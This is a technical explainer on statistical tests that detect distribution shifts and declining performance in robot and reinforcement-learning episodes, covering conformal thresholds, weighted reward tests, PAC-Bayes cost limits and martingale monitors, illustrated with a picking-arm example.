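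A stall is also hard to detect with this model. If carrying lasts 40 time steps on average, the probability that it continues for another time step is 39/40. The probability that a carry that has reached 40 time steps lasts at least 80 more is $(39/40)^{80}$, or about 13 percent. If a healthy arm always takes between 38 and 42 time steps, a carry of 120 should raise an alarm, but under this model it is only mildly unusual. Giving each stage a realistic distribution of durations solves this. The probability of the full record also tends to shrink with every time step, so long episodes look strange if their probabilities are compared directly with those of short ones.

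### Kernels for whole episodes

A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two items are. Two episodes don't have to be equally long for this. The simplest kernel for sequences averages the similarity $k$ over all pairs of readings from the two episodes, whose lengths are $H_x$ and $H_y$:

$$K(x,y)=\frac{1}{H_xH_y}\sum_{i=1}^{H_x}\sum_{j=1}^{H_y}k(x_i,y_j).$$

Without the division, two long episodes could seem nine times as similar as two short ones because they have nine times as many pairs. To compare new episodes with the reference set, the operator can add the average similarity among the new episodes to the average among the reference episodes, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets. The result is large if episodes resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, and the shuffling test gives its p-value.

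This kernel ignores order. It cannot distinguish the lamp records 0011, 1100 and 0101 from the earlier example, because each has two zeros and two ones. The operator can preserve order by giving more weight to pairs of readings from similar times, but then she has to decide whether to measure time in steps or as a percentage of the episode. Other kernels add up the similarity over many ways of aligning two sequences. They can compare episodes that run at different speeds but, like time warping, may miss a delay.

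Computing time can be a problem. With 20 new and 200 reference episodes, there are about 24,000 pairs of episodes and about a billion pairs of readings. A computer can handle that for motor currents, but the operator would have to reduce each camera image to a few numbers first.

### Thresholds that change with the time step

A robot that is working normally may have higher scores while gripping an item than while reaching for it. A single threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during gripping can be too high to catch problems during reaching. FAIL-Detect, the monitor in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), learns only from successful episodes and addresses this problem with a threshold that changes with the time step. *SAFE* sets its thresholds the same way.

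The method is called functional conformal prediction. It divides the successful episodes into two groups. From the first, it computes the average score $\mu_t$ at each time step and a width $\sigma_t$, which is usually larger where scores vary more. It then finds the largest excess of each episode $j$ in the second group,

$$D_j=\max_t\frac{s_{j,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $s_{j,t}$ is the episode's score at time step $t$. It picks a number $h$ that a new successful episode will exceed with probability at most $\alpha$, and sets the threshold at $\mu_t+h\sigma_t$. As with the highest window score, each episode contributes only one number, so the false alarm rate per episode stays below $\alpha$ however long the episodes are.

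The formula in the paper by Xu and colleagues subtracts the score from the average, which would measure dips instead of peaks. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for long manipulation tasks, correctly subtracts the average from the score for an upper threshold, but its formulas compute the average and the excesses from the same episodes, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

Xu and colleagues tested a changing threshold with the action-consistency score from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. That score adds up over the episode, and the original monitor compares it with a constant threshold. In a simulated task where a robot puts a square nut on a peg, the average completion time was 151 time steps. The constant threshold took 352 time steps on average to detect a failure, and the changing one took 119. The constant threshold's delay is expected because the running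 total has to exceed the full-episode totals of nearly all successes before it crosses the threshold. The changing threshold was faster in all eight comparisons but more accurate in only five. In the can-moving task, it was less accurate both with and without a shift.

### Late thresholds and early endings

Neither FAIL-Detect nor *SAFE* explains how its threshold accounts for successful episodes that end early. The formulas in FAIL-Detect assume that every episode has a score at every time step up to a common end. *SAFE* cuts episodes to equal length for the AUROC but doesn't mention doing so for the threshold. The operator could pad the shorter episodes, as in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, or set the threshold at each time step using only the episodes still running.

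In that case, the late thresholds depend on very few episodes. In the nut task, completion times had a standard deviation of 20 time steps. Xu and colleagues computed the average score for one policy from 269 successful episodes. If completion times were normally distributed, about six of these episodes would still have been running after 191 time steps, and only one or two after 201.

The few reference episodes that run long are also atypical. The robot has usually had some difficulty in them, so their scores may be high. High scores would raise the threshold late in the episode, when a struggling robot most needs watching. On the picking arm, every reference episode that lasts beyond 100 time steps includes a slip. After that point, the threshold can be used to detect a second attempt that is going worse than usual, but not an increase in how often slips occur.

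The false alarm guarantee can still hold when episodes differ in length. If the operator takes the largest excess over the time steps each episode lasted, she still gets one number per episode that she can rank. But the test loses power late in an episode. She also needs a rule for a new episode that outlasts all 200 reference episodes, since she has no reference scores for the extra time steps. She could sound an alarm on length alone, since a healthy episode will rarely run that long.

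The guarantee also depends on having enough episodes. In some tests on real robots, Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 episodes in the second group. With 13, even a threshold above all 13 allows a false alarm rate of up to 1/14, or 7 percent, which exceeds the intended limit of 5 percent. The researchers noticed that changing the limit had little effect with so few episodes.

Episodes are also harder to compare when they come from new tasks. *SAFE* sets its thresholds on tasks from training and applies them to others, so the two sets of episodes aren't exchangeable. It exceeded its limit on false alarms on three of five benchmarks. The same time step can also fall at different stages of different tasks. In the tests on a real robot, pressing a button had a limit of 200 time steps and unfolding a cloth had 500, so time step 150 is 75% of the way to the limit in the first task and 30% in the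 second.

*ReAP* (2026), which predicts the risk of failure from a robot's planned actions, measures time in three ways: in time steps, as a share of the episode, and by fixed stages of the task. The share of the episode is hard to use in a running monitor because the episode's length isn't known until it ends. *ReAP* combines each measure with functional conformal prediction and with a simpler method that sets a separate limit for each moment. False alarms accumulate under the simpler method. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent at each of ten independent moments, about 40 percent of healthy episodes will cause an alarm.

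Unequal lengths also make detection times hard to compare. On the picking arm, an alarm after 90 time steps comes 90 percent of the way through a short episode but 30 percent of the way through a long one, although the operator has waited equally long in both. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* therefore divides all detection times for a task by the length of its longest episode.

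### Testing length and endings separately

The methods above either remove length from the comparison or mix it with other evidence. The operator can avoid both by checking separately whether episodes have become longer or shorter, whether they end differently, and whether the contents of episodes of the same kind have changed.

Xu and colleagues' data show why an episode's length and its outcome both matter. In simulation, they raised the camera by ten centimeters during the episode. In the nut task, the average completion time rose from 151 to 195 time steps. In the other three tasks, it rose by at most 5 percent, but the robots failed more often, which a test of length alone would probably have missed. With one policy, for example, the success rate for assembling a frame fell from 77 to 53 percent.

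The kinds of ending should include an intervention by the monitor itself. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses a time-varying threshold to stop episodes that will probably fail, before they cause damage. Such a monitor shortens some episodes, so the operator can't compare the new lengths directly with a reference set recorded without it. She could record a new reference set with the monitor running, or note which episodes it stopped and count them as a separate kind.

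Running each of the three tests at a false alarm rate of 1.67 percent, a third of 5 percent, keeps their combined false alarm rate below 5 percent. A change in how episodes end usually affects their length, so the tests depend on each other, but the method still works.

Suppose 29 of 40 new episodes on the picking arm last 300 time steps, compared with 100 of the 200 reference episodes. Shuffling gives a p-value of 0.007, or 0.014 if she doubles it to allow for a change in either direction. That is below the threshold of 0.0167, so she raises an alarm. Two of the new episodes ended with the item on the floor, which never happened in the reference set. The p-value is 0.027, which is low enough for a single test at 5 percent but not for the threshold she uses here. For the third test, she compares the motor current in the new short episodes with that in the short reference episodes, and does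 the same for the long ones. If she finds no difference, a worn suction cup or more slippery items are more likely causes than a failing motor.

A difference in the third test would be harder to interpret, because a worn cup can also change which items appear in the long episodes. The operator should compare episodes with the same type of item before blaming the motor or the camera.

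## Testing whether rewards or costs have worsened

Two methods from 2021 test whether a robot or agent is doing its job worse than before. Greenberg and Mannor's method compares the rewards at each time step with those in a reference set, and can raise an alarm before an episode ends. Farid and colleagues, in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, record one cost per episode and compare the average with a limit they calculate during training.

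### Weighting the time steps

The obvious test compares the average reward of new episodes with that of the reference episodes. It gives every time step the same weight, even if rewards are much noisier at some time steps than at others. Greenberg and Mannor derive better weights for i.i.d. episodes of equal length $T$. The rewards of one episode form a vector $X=(X_1,\dots,X_T)$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which the operator estimates from the reference episodes.

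Suppose that something goes wrong and the expected reward falls by the same amount $\varepsilon$ at every time step, while $\Sigma$ stays the same. Greenberg and Mannor call this *uniform degradation*. If the rewards have a joint normal distribution, with density $f_{\text{ref}}$ before the change and $f_{\text{new}}$ after it, then

$$2\ln\frac{f_{\text{ref}}(X)}{f_{\text{new}}(X)}=2\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu)+\varepsilon^2\,\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1,$$

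where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no test with the same false alarm rate has more power than one that raises an alarm when this ratio is low. The rewards affect the ratio only through

$$s=\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

so the best test raises an alarm when $s$ is low. The formula for $s$ doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so the operator doesn't need to know how large the drop is. In effect, $s$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weight of each time step is the sum of its row in $\Sigma^{-1}$.

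For example, suppose an episode has two time steps with independent rewards, and their variances are 1 and 100. The weights are then 1 and 0.01. If both rewards fall by 1 unit, their plain sum falls by 2, which is only 0.2 of its standard deviation of about 10. The weighted sum falls by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation. Greenberg and Mannor measure the advantage as

$$G^2=\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma\mathbf 1)}{T^2}=\frac{1.01\times 101}{4}=25.5.$$

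The plain mean therefore needs 25.5 times as many episodes as the weighted test to reach the same power. With normally distributed rewards, a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, the weighted test takes 7 episodes and the plain mean takes 157. Even dropping the second reward would work better than averaging it in at full weight.

The weights also change if the two rewards are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, they become 1.27 and −0.05. The second weight is negative because an unusually high second reward suggests that luck also raised the first, which the test corrects for.

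Real rewards are rarely normally distributed, and without normality some other test might be better than the weighted one. But Greenberg and Mannor prove that, for a small uniform drop in rewards, the weighted test still has at least as much power as the plain mean if it covers enough episodes, because the weighted sum and the mean are then both approximately normal by the central limit theorem. This condition depends on how many episodes the test covers, not on how long the monitor has been running.

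The weighted test doesn't always have a strict advantage when the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ (the variances along its principal directions) differ, although Greenberg and Mannor state that it does. For example, two rewards with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5, but by symmetry they get equal weights, so the weighted test is the same as the plain mean and $G^2$ is 1.

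### Partly observed episodes

The test can also include an episode that is still running. Episodes are independent, so the unfinished one adds a separate term to the sum. If the robot has completed $\tau$ time steps, the operator takes the first $\tau$ rows and columns of $\Sigma$, inverts this smaller matrix, and uses the row sums of the inverse as the weights.

The weights can change as an episode goes on. In the correlated example, the first reward has a weight of 1 until the second arrives, and 1.27 after that. The threshold also depends on how much of the episode the robot has completed. To set it, the operator draws whole episodes from the reference set, cuts the last one to the same length as the unfinished episode, and calculates $s$ for many such draws.

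The picking arm's episodes have two lengths, so its operator first has to make them the same length. She can add rewards of zero to every short episode until it has 300 time steps, which leaves its total unchanged. But the arm's reward is only a point for success and a fixed deduction per time step, so all short episodes in her reference set would have identical rewards, and so would all long ones. A covariance matrix estimated from only two patterns has no inverse. She would learn just as much by counting the long episodes. The weighted test becomes useful if she adds a deduction that varies, such as one for the current the motors use.

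### When only part of an episode gets worse

Many faults affect only some time steps. A weak suction pump, for example, matters only while the arm is carrying an item. Greenberg and Mannor therefore also consider *partial degradation*, in which the expected reward falls by $\varepsilon$ at a share $p$ of the time steps and the operator doesn't know which.

An exact test would have to try every possible set of affected time steps. If an episode has 40 time steps and 36 are affected, there are 91,390 sets. The paper's shortcut is to calculate $\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu)$ for each episode under test, which gives one value per time step, and then total the values at each time step across episodes. The statistic is the sum of the lowest 36 of the 40 totals. For small drops, this test has nearly the greatest possible power. Leaving out the highest totals makes it harder for a few unusually good time steps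 to hide a decline in the rest. In the experiments, $p$, the fraction of time steps assumed to be affected, was 0.9.

Both tests can miss a serious decline if the most heavily weighted rewards improve. In the example with independent rewards, suppose the first reward rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 10. The total reward falls by 9.8, but the weighted sum rises by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the uniform test is less likely to raise an alarm than before the change.

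The partial test with $p=0.5$ keeps only the lower of the two totals. Over 100 episodes, the second time step's total falls to about −10. But the first time step's total has a standard deviation of 10 even when nothing has changed, so a false alarm rate of 5 percent requires a threshold of about −16. The partial test therefore misses the decline too, while the plain mean detects it with 80 percent power after 7 episodes.

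### Setting a threshold for repeated tests

In one of the experiments, the monitor ran 20 times per episode for 30 episodes and looked back over two different spans each time, giving 1,200 chances of a false alarm. Dividing 5 percent by 1,200 would give a limit of 0.00004 per test, which would be much too strict because consecutive tests share most of their data.

Greenberg and Mannor instead find the limit by simulation. They call the method BFAR, for bootstrap for false alarm rate control. It works as follows:

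1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and join them into one long stream.
2. Run the monitor along this stream exactly as in deployment, with the same testing times and the same spans of past data.
3. Record the smallest p-value that occurs anywhere in the stream.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
5. Use the 5 percent quantile of the recorded values as the threshold. If 50 of the 1,000 streams have a smallest p-value below 0.0008, the monitor should raise an alarm when a p-value falls below 0.0008.

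The same procedure works for any statistic and for several statistics at once. The operator needs to run it only once, before deployment. It took about 30 minutes on a single processor core for each combination of simulated robot and statistic.

The individual p-values also come from resampling, and with 999 resamples none can be below 0.001. If more than 5 percent of the simulated streams reach 0.001, the threshold is also 0.001, and the monitor can never raise an alarm because that requires a p-value below the threshold. The published algorithm checks for this and prompts the operator to use more resamples or relax the false alarm limit.

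BFAR assumes that episodes are independent, so if episodes from the same bin resemble each other, the operator should draw whole bins rather than single episodes. Farid and colleagues also object that the method gives no statistical guarantee on detection. Its false alarm rate is estimated from a limited reference set, so experiments are needed to check its accuracy.

### Experiments with three simulated robots

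Greenberg and Mannor tested their method on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated person that has to walk without falling. For each one, they trained an agent, froze its policy and recorded the reference set. They then ran the agent 100 times for each change they made to the simulation. Each run began with some episodes in the unchanged simulation, which gave the monitor a history of normal data.

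| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes over which the false alarm rate is 5 percent | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Episodes the tests look back on | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Tests per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |

When nothing had changed, every test had a false alarm rate close to 5 percent, even though the rewards were neither independent nor normal. BFAR used only the reference episodes, so this is good evidence that it works when the episodes are i.i.d.

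One change increased the control cost, a deduction for the force the agent uses. The new tests detected it in every run for all three robots, usually within a few episodes. They also detected noise in Pendulum's actions every time. The plain mean and two other standard tests had very poor detection rates for these changes. The other two were CUSUM, which adds up shortfalls over time, and Hotelling's test, which looks for any change in the mean vector, including improvements.

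The plain mean failed to detect the change in Pendulum even when the control cost rose to 300 percent of its normal value. In a two-step episode with variances of 1 and 100,000, as unequal as the most extreme ones in Pendulum, $G^2$ would be about 25,000, so the plain mean would have almost no chance of detecting a change within 30 episodes.

Raising the control cost is a favorable case for the new tests because it lowers rewards almost uniformly. A frozen agent moves exactly as before, but each unit of force incurs a larger penalty.

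Looking back over two spans was useful because, in HalfCheetah, the tests could quickly detect a 30 percent increase in control cost from the last 5 episodes but needed the last 50 to detect a 10 percent increase. The standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 time steps of a HalfCheetah episode than with one or even ten complete episodes, because the later rewards are noisier and these tests give them too much weight. Greenberg points out that even many more episodes did not fully make up for this.

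The uniform test failed in Pendulum with a longer pole because some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. The partial test worked despite a similar problem in HalfCheetah under stronger gravity, but it also failed in Pendulum because the weights were too unequal.

With a shorter pole, the tests raised an alarm because the heavily weighted rewards fell, even though the average reward rose. Greenberg and Mannor count this as a success, since such an alarm can reveal a small change before it does damage. An operator who cares only about the total reward would call it a false alarm.

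Only a mixed test gave reasonable results for every change. It runs several tests in parallel and raises an alarm if any of them has a sufficiently low p-value. BFAR adjusts the threshold to account for the extra chances of a false alarm. According to the main text, the mixed test combines the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial test, but an appendix lists only the plain mean and the partial test.

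Combining tests reduces power only slightly. In the two-step example, an operator could run both the weighted test and the plain mean, each at a false alarm rate of 2.5 percent. Detecting a uniform drop of 1 unit would then take 8 episodes instead of 7, and detecting the decline that the weighted test misses would take 9 instead of 7.

### How many reference episodes the test needs

Few operators can record 10,000 episodes on a real robot. Greenberg and Mannor therefore repeated some of their HalfCheetah tests with smaller reference sets. Some of the weights were still noisy with 100 episodes, but 300 were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably, and 3,000 were almost as good as 10,000. Detection rates were similar at all sizes for the two changes they tried, a 30 percent higher control cost and 10 percent weaker gravity.

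The figure of 300 depends on how many numbers the operator has to estimate. With rewards averaged over 25 time steps, $\Sigma$ had 40 rows and 820 different entries. Without averaging, it would have had about 500,000, and an estimate from 300 episodes would not have been invertible. The picking arm's operator has only 200 episodes. If she adds a variable deduction and extends every episode to 300 time steps, she can average over every 30 time steps, which leaves ten averages and 55 entries. She should still check the false alarm rate on episodes she hasn't used to estimate $\Sigma$.

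### Comparing costs with a limit from training

Farid, Veer and Majumdar presented their test at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2021, and later extended it with Divyanshu Pachisia. The test uses only one cost per episode, so costs can arise in any way within an episode and episodes can be any length, as long as the episodes are independent.

The test first needs an upper limit on the policy's expected cost under training conditions. The average cost in training is too optimistic, because training has fitted the policy to those very environments. Farid and colleagues correct for this with PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a learned rule can do on new data. Before training, they choose a probability distribution $P_0$ over possible policies. Training turns it into another distribution $P$, from which they draw one policy $\pi$ and freeze it. With probability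 at least $1-\delta$, its expected cost is at most

$$\overline C=C_S(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\|P_0)+\ln\bigl(2\sqrt m/(\delta/2)^3\bigr)}{2m}},$$

where $C_S(\pi)$ is its average cost in the $m$ training environments and $D_2$ measures how far training has moved the distribution. With $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 training environments, the margin added to the average cost is at least 0.03.

An operator who didn't train the policy herself can get a limit from reference episodes recorded after training. With 200 episodes and 99 percent confidence, the margin is

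$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2\times 200}}\approx 0.11.$$

The earlier formula $p\leq e^{-2n\tau^2}$, for $n$ new episodes whose average cost exceeds the limit $\overline C$ by $\tau$, comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent costs between 0 and 1. If the robot is doing no worse than in training, its expected cost is at most $\overline C$, so the new average is at least $\tau$ above the expected cost, and the inequality bounds the probability of such an excess occurring by chance. To bring this bound down to 0.05, the operator needs $n\geq\ln 20/(2\tau^2)$, or about $1.5/\tau^2$, episodes. Halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore raises the number of episodes from 38 to 150.

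The test is slow because it is so general. Suppose the picking arm's operator assigns a cost of 1 to every long episode and 0 to every short one. The reference average is 0.5, so her limit is about 0.61. A worn suction cup raises the average cost to 0.7, and the test then takes about 175 episodes to trigger an alarm. Counting long episodes had a 70 percent chance of detecting the same wear in 40 episodes, although that method assumed she knew the normal rate exactly.

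### Three possible verdicts

The second version of the test subtracts a safety margin, $\gamma=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/(2n)}$, from the average cost of the new episodes and raises an alarm if the result is still above $\overline C$. Its false alarm rate for the batch is at most $\delta+\delta'$, which includes the chance that the limit from training was wrong. With ten episodes, $\delta=0.01$ and $\delta'=0.04$, the new average has to exceed the limit by 0.40 to raise an alarm. The p-value version with a threshold of 0.05 requires an excess of 0.39.

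Both versions can also show that the robot is doing no worse than in training, if the new average cost is clearly below a lower limit on the training cost. This is hard to show for a good policy, because its cost is already close to zero. Even if the lower limit were 0.1, the p-value version would return "unknown" for a robot that never fails until it had completed 150 episodes.

The limit on missed shifts covers only cases in which the test wrongly reports that the robot is doing no worse. A verdict of "unknown" doesn't count as a miss, so a test that always returned "unknown" would satisfy any limit. An operator who needs to be warned of a decline therefore also has to know the test's power.

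### Experiments with a robot arm and a drone

Farid and colleagues trained their grasping arm in simulation on 500 mugs, placed at random in a square 10 centimeters wide, and reported an upper bound of 0.1 on the expected cost. The formula above gives a margin of at least 0.14 for 500 mugs, so they probably used a tighter bound.

They then placed the mugs in larger squares. With batches of ten, the simulated arm triggered an alarm when the square was 40 centimeters wide, and the real arm when it was 50. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least five of ten grasps fail, so smaller declines went undetected. When every cost is 0 or 1, an exact binomial test is more powerful. If the failure rate is at most 10 percent, the probability of four or more failures in ten grasps is at most 1.3 percent, so four would be enough for an alarm. The change from mugs to bowls was much easier to detect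 because it caused so many failures.

The drone had to fly between cylinders. The cost was 0 if the drone stayed at least a set distance from every obstacle and rose to 1 as it came closer. The researchers tested 2,000 simulated batches of ten flights at each level of difficulty. Neither version called a harder setting "no worse" or raised an alarm for an easier one, but both often returned "unknown" when the difference from training was small.

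The user can detect smaller cost increases by accepting more false alarms. One test allowed a false alarm rate of up to 90 percent. At that setting, a batch of ten triggers an alarm when its average cost is only 0.08 above the limit, instead of 0.40.

With the real drone, ten flights per setting were not always enough. The test raised no alarm when the policy moved from simulation to reality or when there were fewer obstacles, but it also raised none when the gaps between obstacles were smaller. With the smaller gaps, the upper bound on the p-value was 0.19, which means the average cost was about 0.29 above the upper bound from training. At the same average cost, about 19 flights would have been enough to raise an alarm.

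### Testing after every episode

The p-value for costs is valid for one batch whose size the operator chose in advance. If she recalculates it after every episode and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, her false-alarm rate can exceed 5 percent. Farid and colleagues leave continuous monitoring to future work. A simple solution is to plan tests after 10, 20, 30 and 40 episodes, each with a 1.25 percent false-alarm limit. After 40 episodes, she needs a gap of 0.23 instead of 0.19 to raise an alarm.

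*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test that a user can check after every episode. Suppose the normal failure rate is at most 10 percent and the user wants to detect a rise to 50 percent. The user starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5 after every failure and by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after every success, and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. If the failure rate stays at or below 10 percent, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/20. Five failures in ten episodes would take the score to about 165. The paper's version combines several possible failure rates, so the user doesn't have to guess the right one.

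The episodes don't have to be independent for this test, as long as the probability of failure never exceeds 10 percent, whatever happened in earlier episodes. A box that stays jammed in a corner for several episodes could violate this condition. The paper considers attackers who adapt to the monitor, and proves that the number of extra failures they can cause before an alarm grows at most with the square root of the planned number of episodes. An attacker with four times as many episodes can therefore cause only about twice as many extra failures.

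*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents an alarm for cases where the right answers, and therefore the true losses, are unknown. The method estimates a lower limit on a model's error and raises an alarm when the error rises above a tolerance that the user sets, so it can ignore a small decline. It controls false alarms, but the researchers acknowledge that it can be slow to react because it combines two cautious estimates. It is a general method for learned models and would still need adapting to robot episodes.

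Changes are also hard to detect while agents are still learning, because learning itself changes their rewards. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors on teams of such agents. In one case, only one of three runs triggered an alarm, long after the change. *DARLING* (2026) uses alarms to decide when an agent should restart learning. It keeps a separate record of rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and time step, which is practical only when there are few combinations.

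Rewards may also reveal a shift later than other measurements do. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) reports 168 trials in which researchers disturbed a reinforcement-learning agent or its environment. A monitor that tracked how the agent's actions and observations relate took a median of 42 observation windows to detect the disturbance, compared with 184 for a reward monitor. Both monitors used a simple threshold of three standard deviations, so the result doesn't show how quickly a test with weighted rewards would have detected the disturbance.

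## Testing whether sensor data have changed across episodes

Rewards and costs are a small part of what a robot records. A test of the sensor data can use the rest, such as camera images, and doesn't require anyone to judge how well each episode went. The operator can collect a batch of new episodes and test it once, or update a running score after every episode.

### Shuffling whole episodes

The shuffling test, or *permutation test*, is valid only if the operator shuffles exchangeable units. For a robot, these are usually whole episodes.

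Suppose the picking arm handles boxes and bottles equally often, and every image of an episode shows the same item. The operator compares four new episodes with four old ones, each with 100 images. By chance, three of the new episodes and one of the old ones show a bottle, so bottles appear in 75 percent of the new images and 25 percent of the old ones. If she shuffles the 800 images between the two groups, she will almost never get such a large difference, because it is about 14 times the standard error. If she shuffles whole episodes instead, 17 of the 70 possible splits put at least three of the four bottle episodes in the new group, so the p-value is 0.24, which is no reason for an alarm.

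Shuffling individual images can cause false alarms because it creates episodes that the arm could never produce, in which the item keeps changing from a box to a bottle and back. In this example, the two groups contain different numbers of bottles 73 percent of the time even when nothing has changed, and shuffling images would raise an alarm in each of those cases. Shuffling whole episodes avoids this problem but requires enough episodes. Three new and three old episodes can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value cannot be below 0.05.

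The operator also has to choose a statistic. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to the Alibi Detect software library, notes that even a small grayscale image contains 40,000 numbers, and recommends reducing images to a few features before testing. The kernel comparison for whole episodes, known as the *maximum mean discrepancy*, can also detect changes in how the features relate, which separate tests of each feature miss. Another option is to train a classifier to tell new data from old. If the classifier does better than chance on data not used to train it, the distribution has changed.

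When an engineer trains a classifier to tell new robot data from reference data, she has to keep each episode entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Otherwise the classifier may recognize a dented box from training and label other images of it correctly, even if nothing has changed. For example, she could train on ten of 20 new episodes, along with reference episodes, and pair each of the other ten with a reference episode that wasn't used in training. The classifier predicts which episode in each pair is new. If nothing has changed, it has a 1.1 percent chance of getting at least nine of the ten pairs right.

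### A score that the operator can check at any time

A batch test is valid for one look at the data. An operator who wants to check after every episode can use a *martingale*, a sequence of numbers whose expected next value, given all values so far, is the present value:

$$\mathbb E[M_{n+1}\mid M_1,\dots,M_n]=M_n.$$

A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* states *Doob's inequality*, which limits how often a martingale gets large:

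$$P\Bigl(\max_{0\le n\le N}M_n\ge C\Bigr)\le\frac{\mathbb E[\max(M_N,0)]}{C}.$$

If the martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the right-hand side is $1/C$. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar, never goes into debt and stops as soon as she has 100 dollars will still have one dollar on average. If she reached 100 dollars more than 1 percent of the time, her average would be more than one dollar. The bound doesn't depend on $N$, so it holds however long the game lasts.

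To use this, the operator needs a score that behaves like money in a fair game when nothing has changed and grows after a shift. A *conformal test martingale* does this with p-values. It ranks each new episode among all earlier ones, including earlier new ones. With ties broken at random, the resulting p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 as long as the episodes are exchangeable. The operator then multiplies her score by a number that is high for small p-values and averages 1 over all of them. One choice that Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest is

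$$f(p)=\frac{1-\lambda p}{1-\lambda/2}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.9, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2. Eight p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise the score above 100. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that anyone can simulate this score for unchanged data by replacing the p-values with random numbers. An operator who plans to stop after 1,000 episodes could use this simulation to find a threshold below 100 that still limits false alarms to 1 percent.

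*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that conformal test martingales can miss a shift because the changed episodes join the group that later ones are ranked against, so the later ones soon look normal. If the shift happened before the first recording, all the data are exchangeable and the score doesn't grow. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of 50 conformal test martingales detected a shift that began early in a deployment and lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent.

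### Predicting which image is newer

Luo and colleagues replace the ranking with a prediction task. They take one random image from each episode and divide the reference images into training pairs and a held-back group. A neural network learns from the training pairs to predict which of two images is newer. After each new episode, the network makes this prediction for the new image and one held-back image. It then trains briefly on that pair, which takes less than two seconds on a laptop.

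If $S_n$ is the number of correct predictions after $n$ episodes, the score is

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{(0.5+0.5e)^n}.$$

Each correct prediction multiplies the score by 1.462, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.538. These factors average 1, so the score is a martingale if every prediction has an even chance of being right. In that case, raising an alarm when the score reaches 100 gives at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. The earliest possible alarm comes after 13 correct predictions in a row.

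If the network is right with probability $q$, the logarithm of the score grows on average by $q-0.62$ per episode. At 70 percent accuracy, the alarm takes about 58 episodes. Below 62 percent, the score tends to shrink even when the network does better than chance. At 60 percent, the alarm still goes off by luck in a little under half of all cases, but it never goes off in the rest.

The factors 1.462 and 0.538 are best for a network that is right 73 percent of the time. For any other accuracy $q$, the score grows fastest with factors of $2q$ and $2(1-q)$:

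| Accuracy of the network | Episodes to an alarm with the published factors | Episodes with the best factors for that accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | often no alarm | 229 |
| 70% | 58 | 56 |
| 80% | 26 | 24 |
| 90% | 16 | 13 |

The operator doesn't know the network's accuracy beforehand, but she can run two scores that start at one half each, one with the published factors and one with 1.2 and 0.8. Their sum is also a martingale. If she raises the alarm when the sum reaches 100, detection takes about four extra episodes at 80 percent accuracy, but a network with 60 percent accuracy becomes useful.

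### Does the 1 percent limit hold?

The proof by Luo and colleagues has a gap. It shows that each prediction, considered alone, is right with probability one half when the data are exchangeable. Its only other assumption is that the predictions are exchangeable, which is not enough. Suppose one coin toss decides whether all predictions are right or all are wrong. These predictions are exchangeable, and each is right with probability one half, but the score reaches 100 in half of all cases. For the limit to hold, each prediction must be right with probability one half *given all the earlier ones*.

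The network can keep learning from past pairs of episodes if every new pair consists of two episodes that the monitor has never used before. In *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, Saha and Ramdas (2023) build a test on separate pairs of consecutive observations. Under exchangeability, both orders of a pair are equally likely given its two members, whatever happened in earlier pairs. The same reasoning works for pairs of one old and one new episode, so past pairs contain no information about the order of the next one.

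However, each new episode uses up an old one. If the picking arm's operator held back 100 episodes, they would last just over half an hour of work, so she would be tempted to reuse them.

Reusing old images makes the predictions depend on each other. In the extreme case, there is only one old image, and the network might simply give every image a number and pick the one with the higher number as newer. If the old image has a low number, the network will be right repeatedly. It gets the first 13 predictions right whenever the old image has the lowest number of all 14 images, which happens with probability 1/14. With fresh pairs, the probability would be 1/8,192. If more than 62 percent of all images have higher numbers than the old image, the test's score grows without limit, so the operator has at least a 38 percent chance of eventually getting a false alarm.

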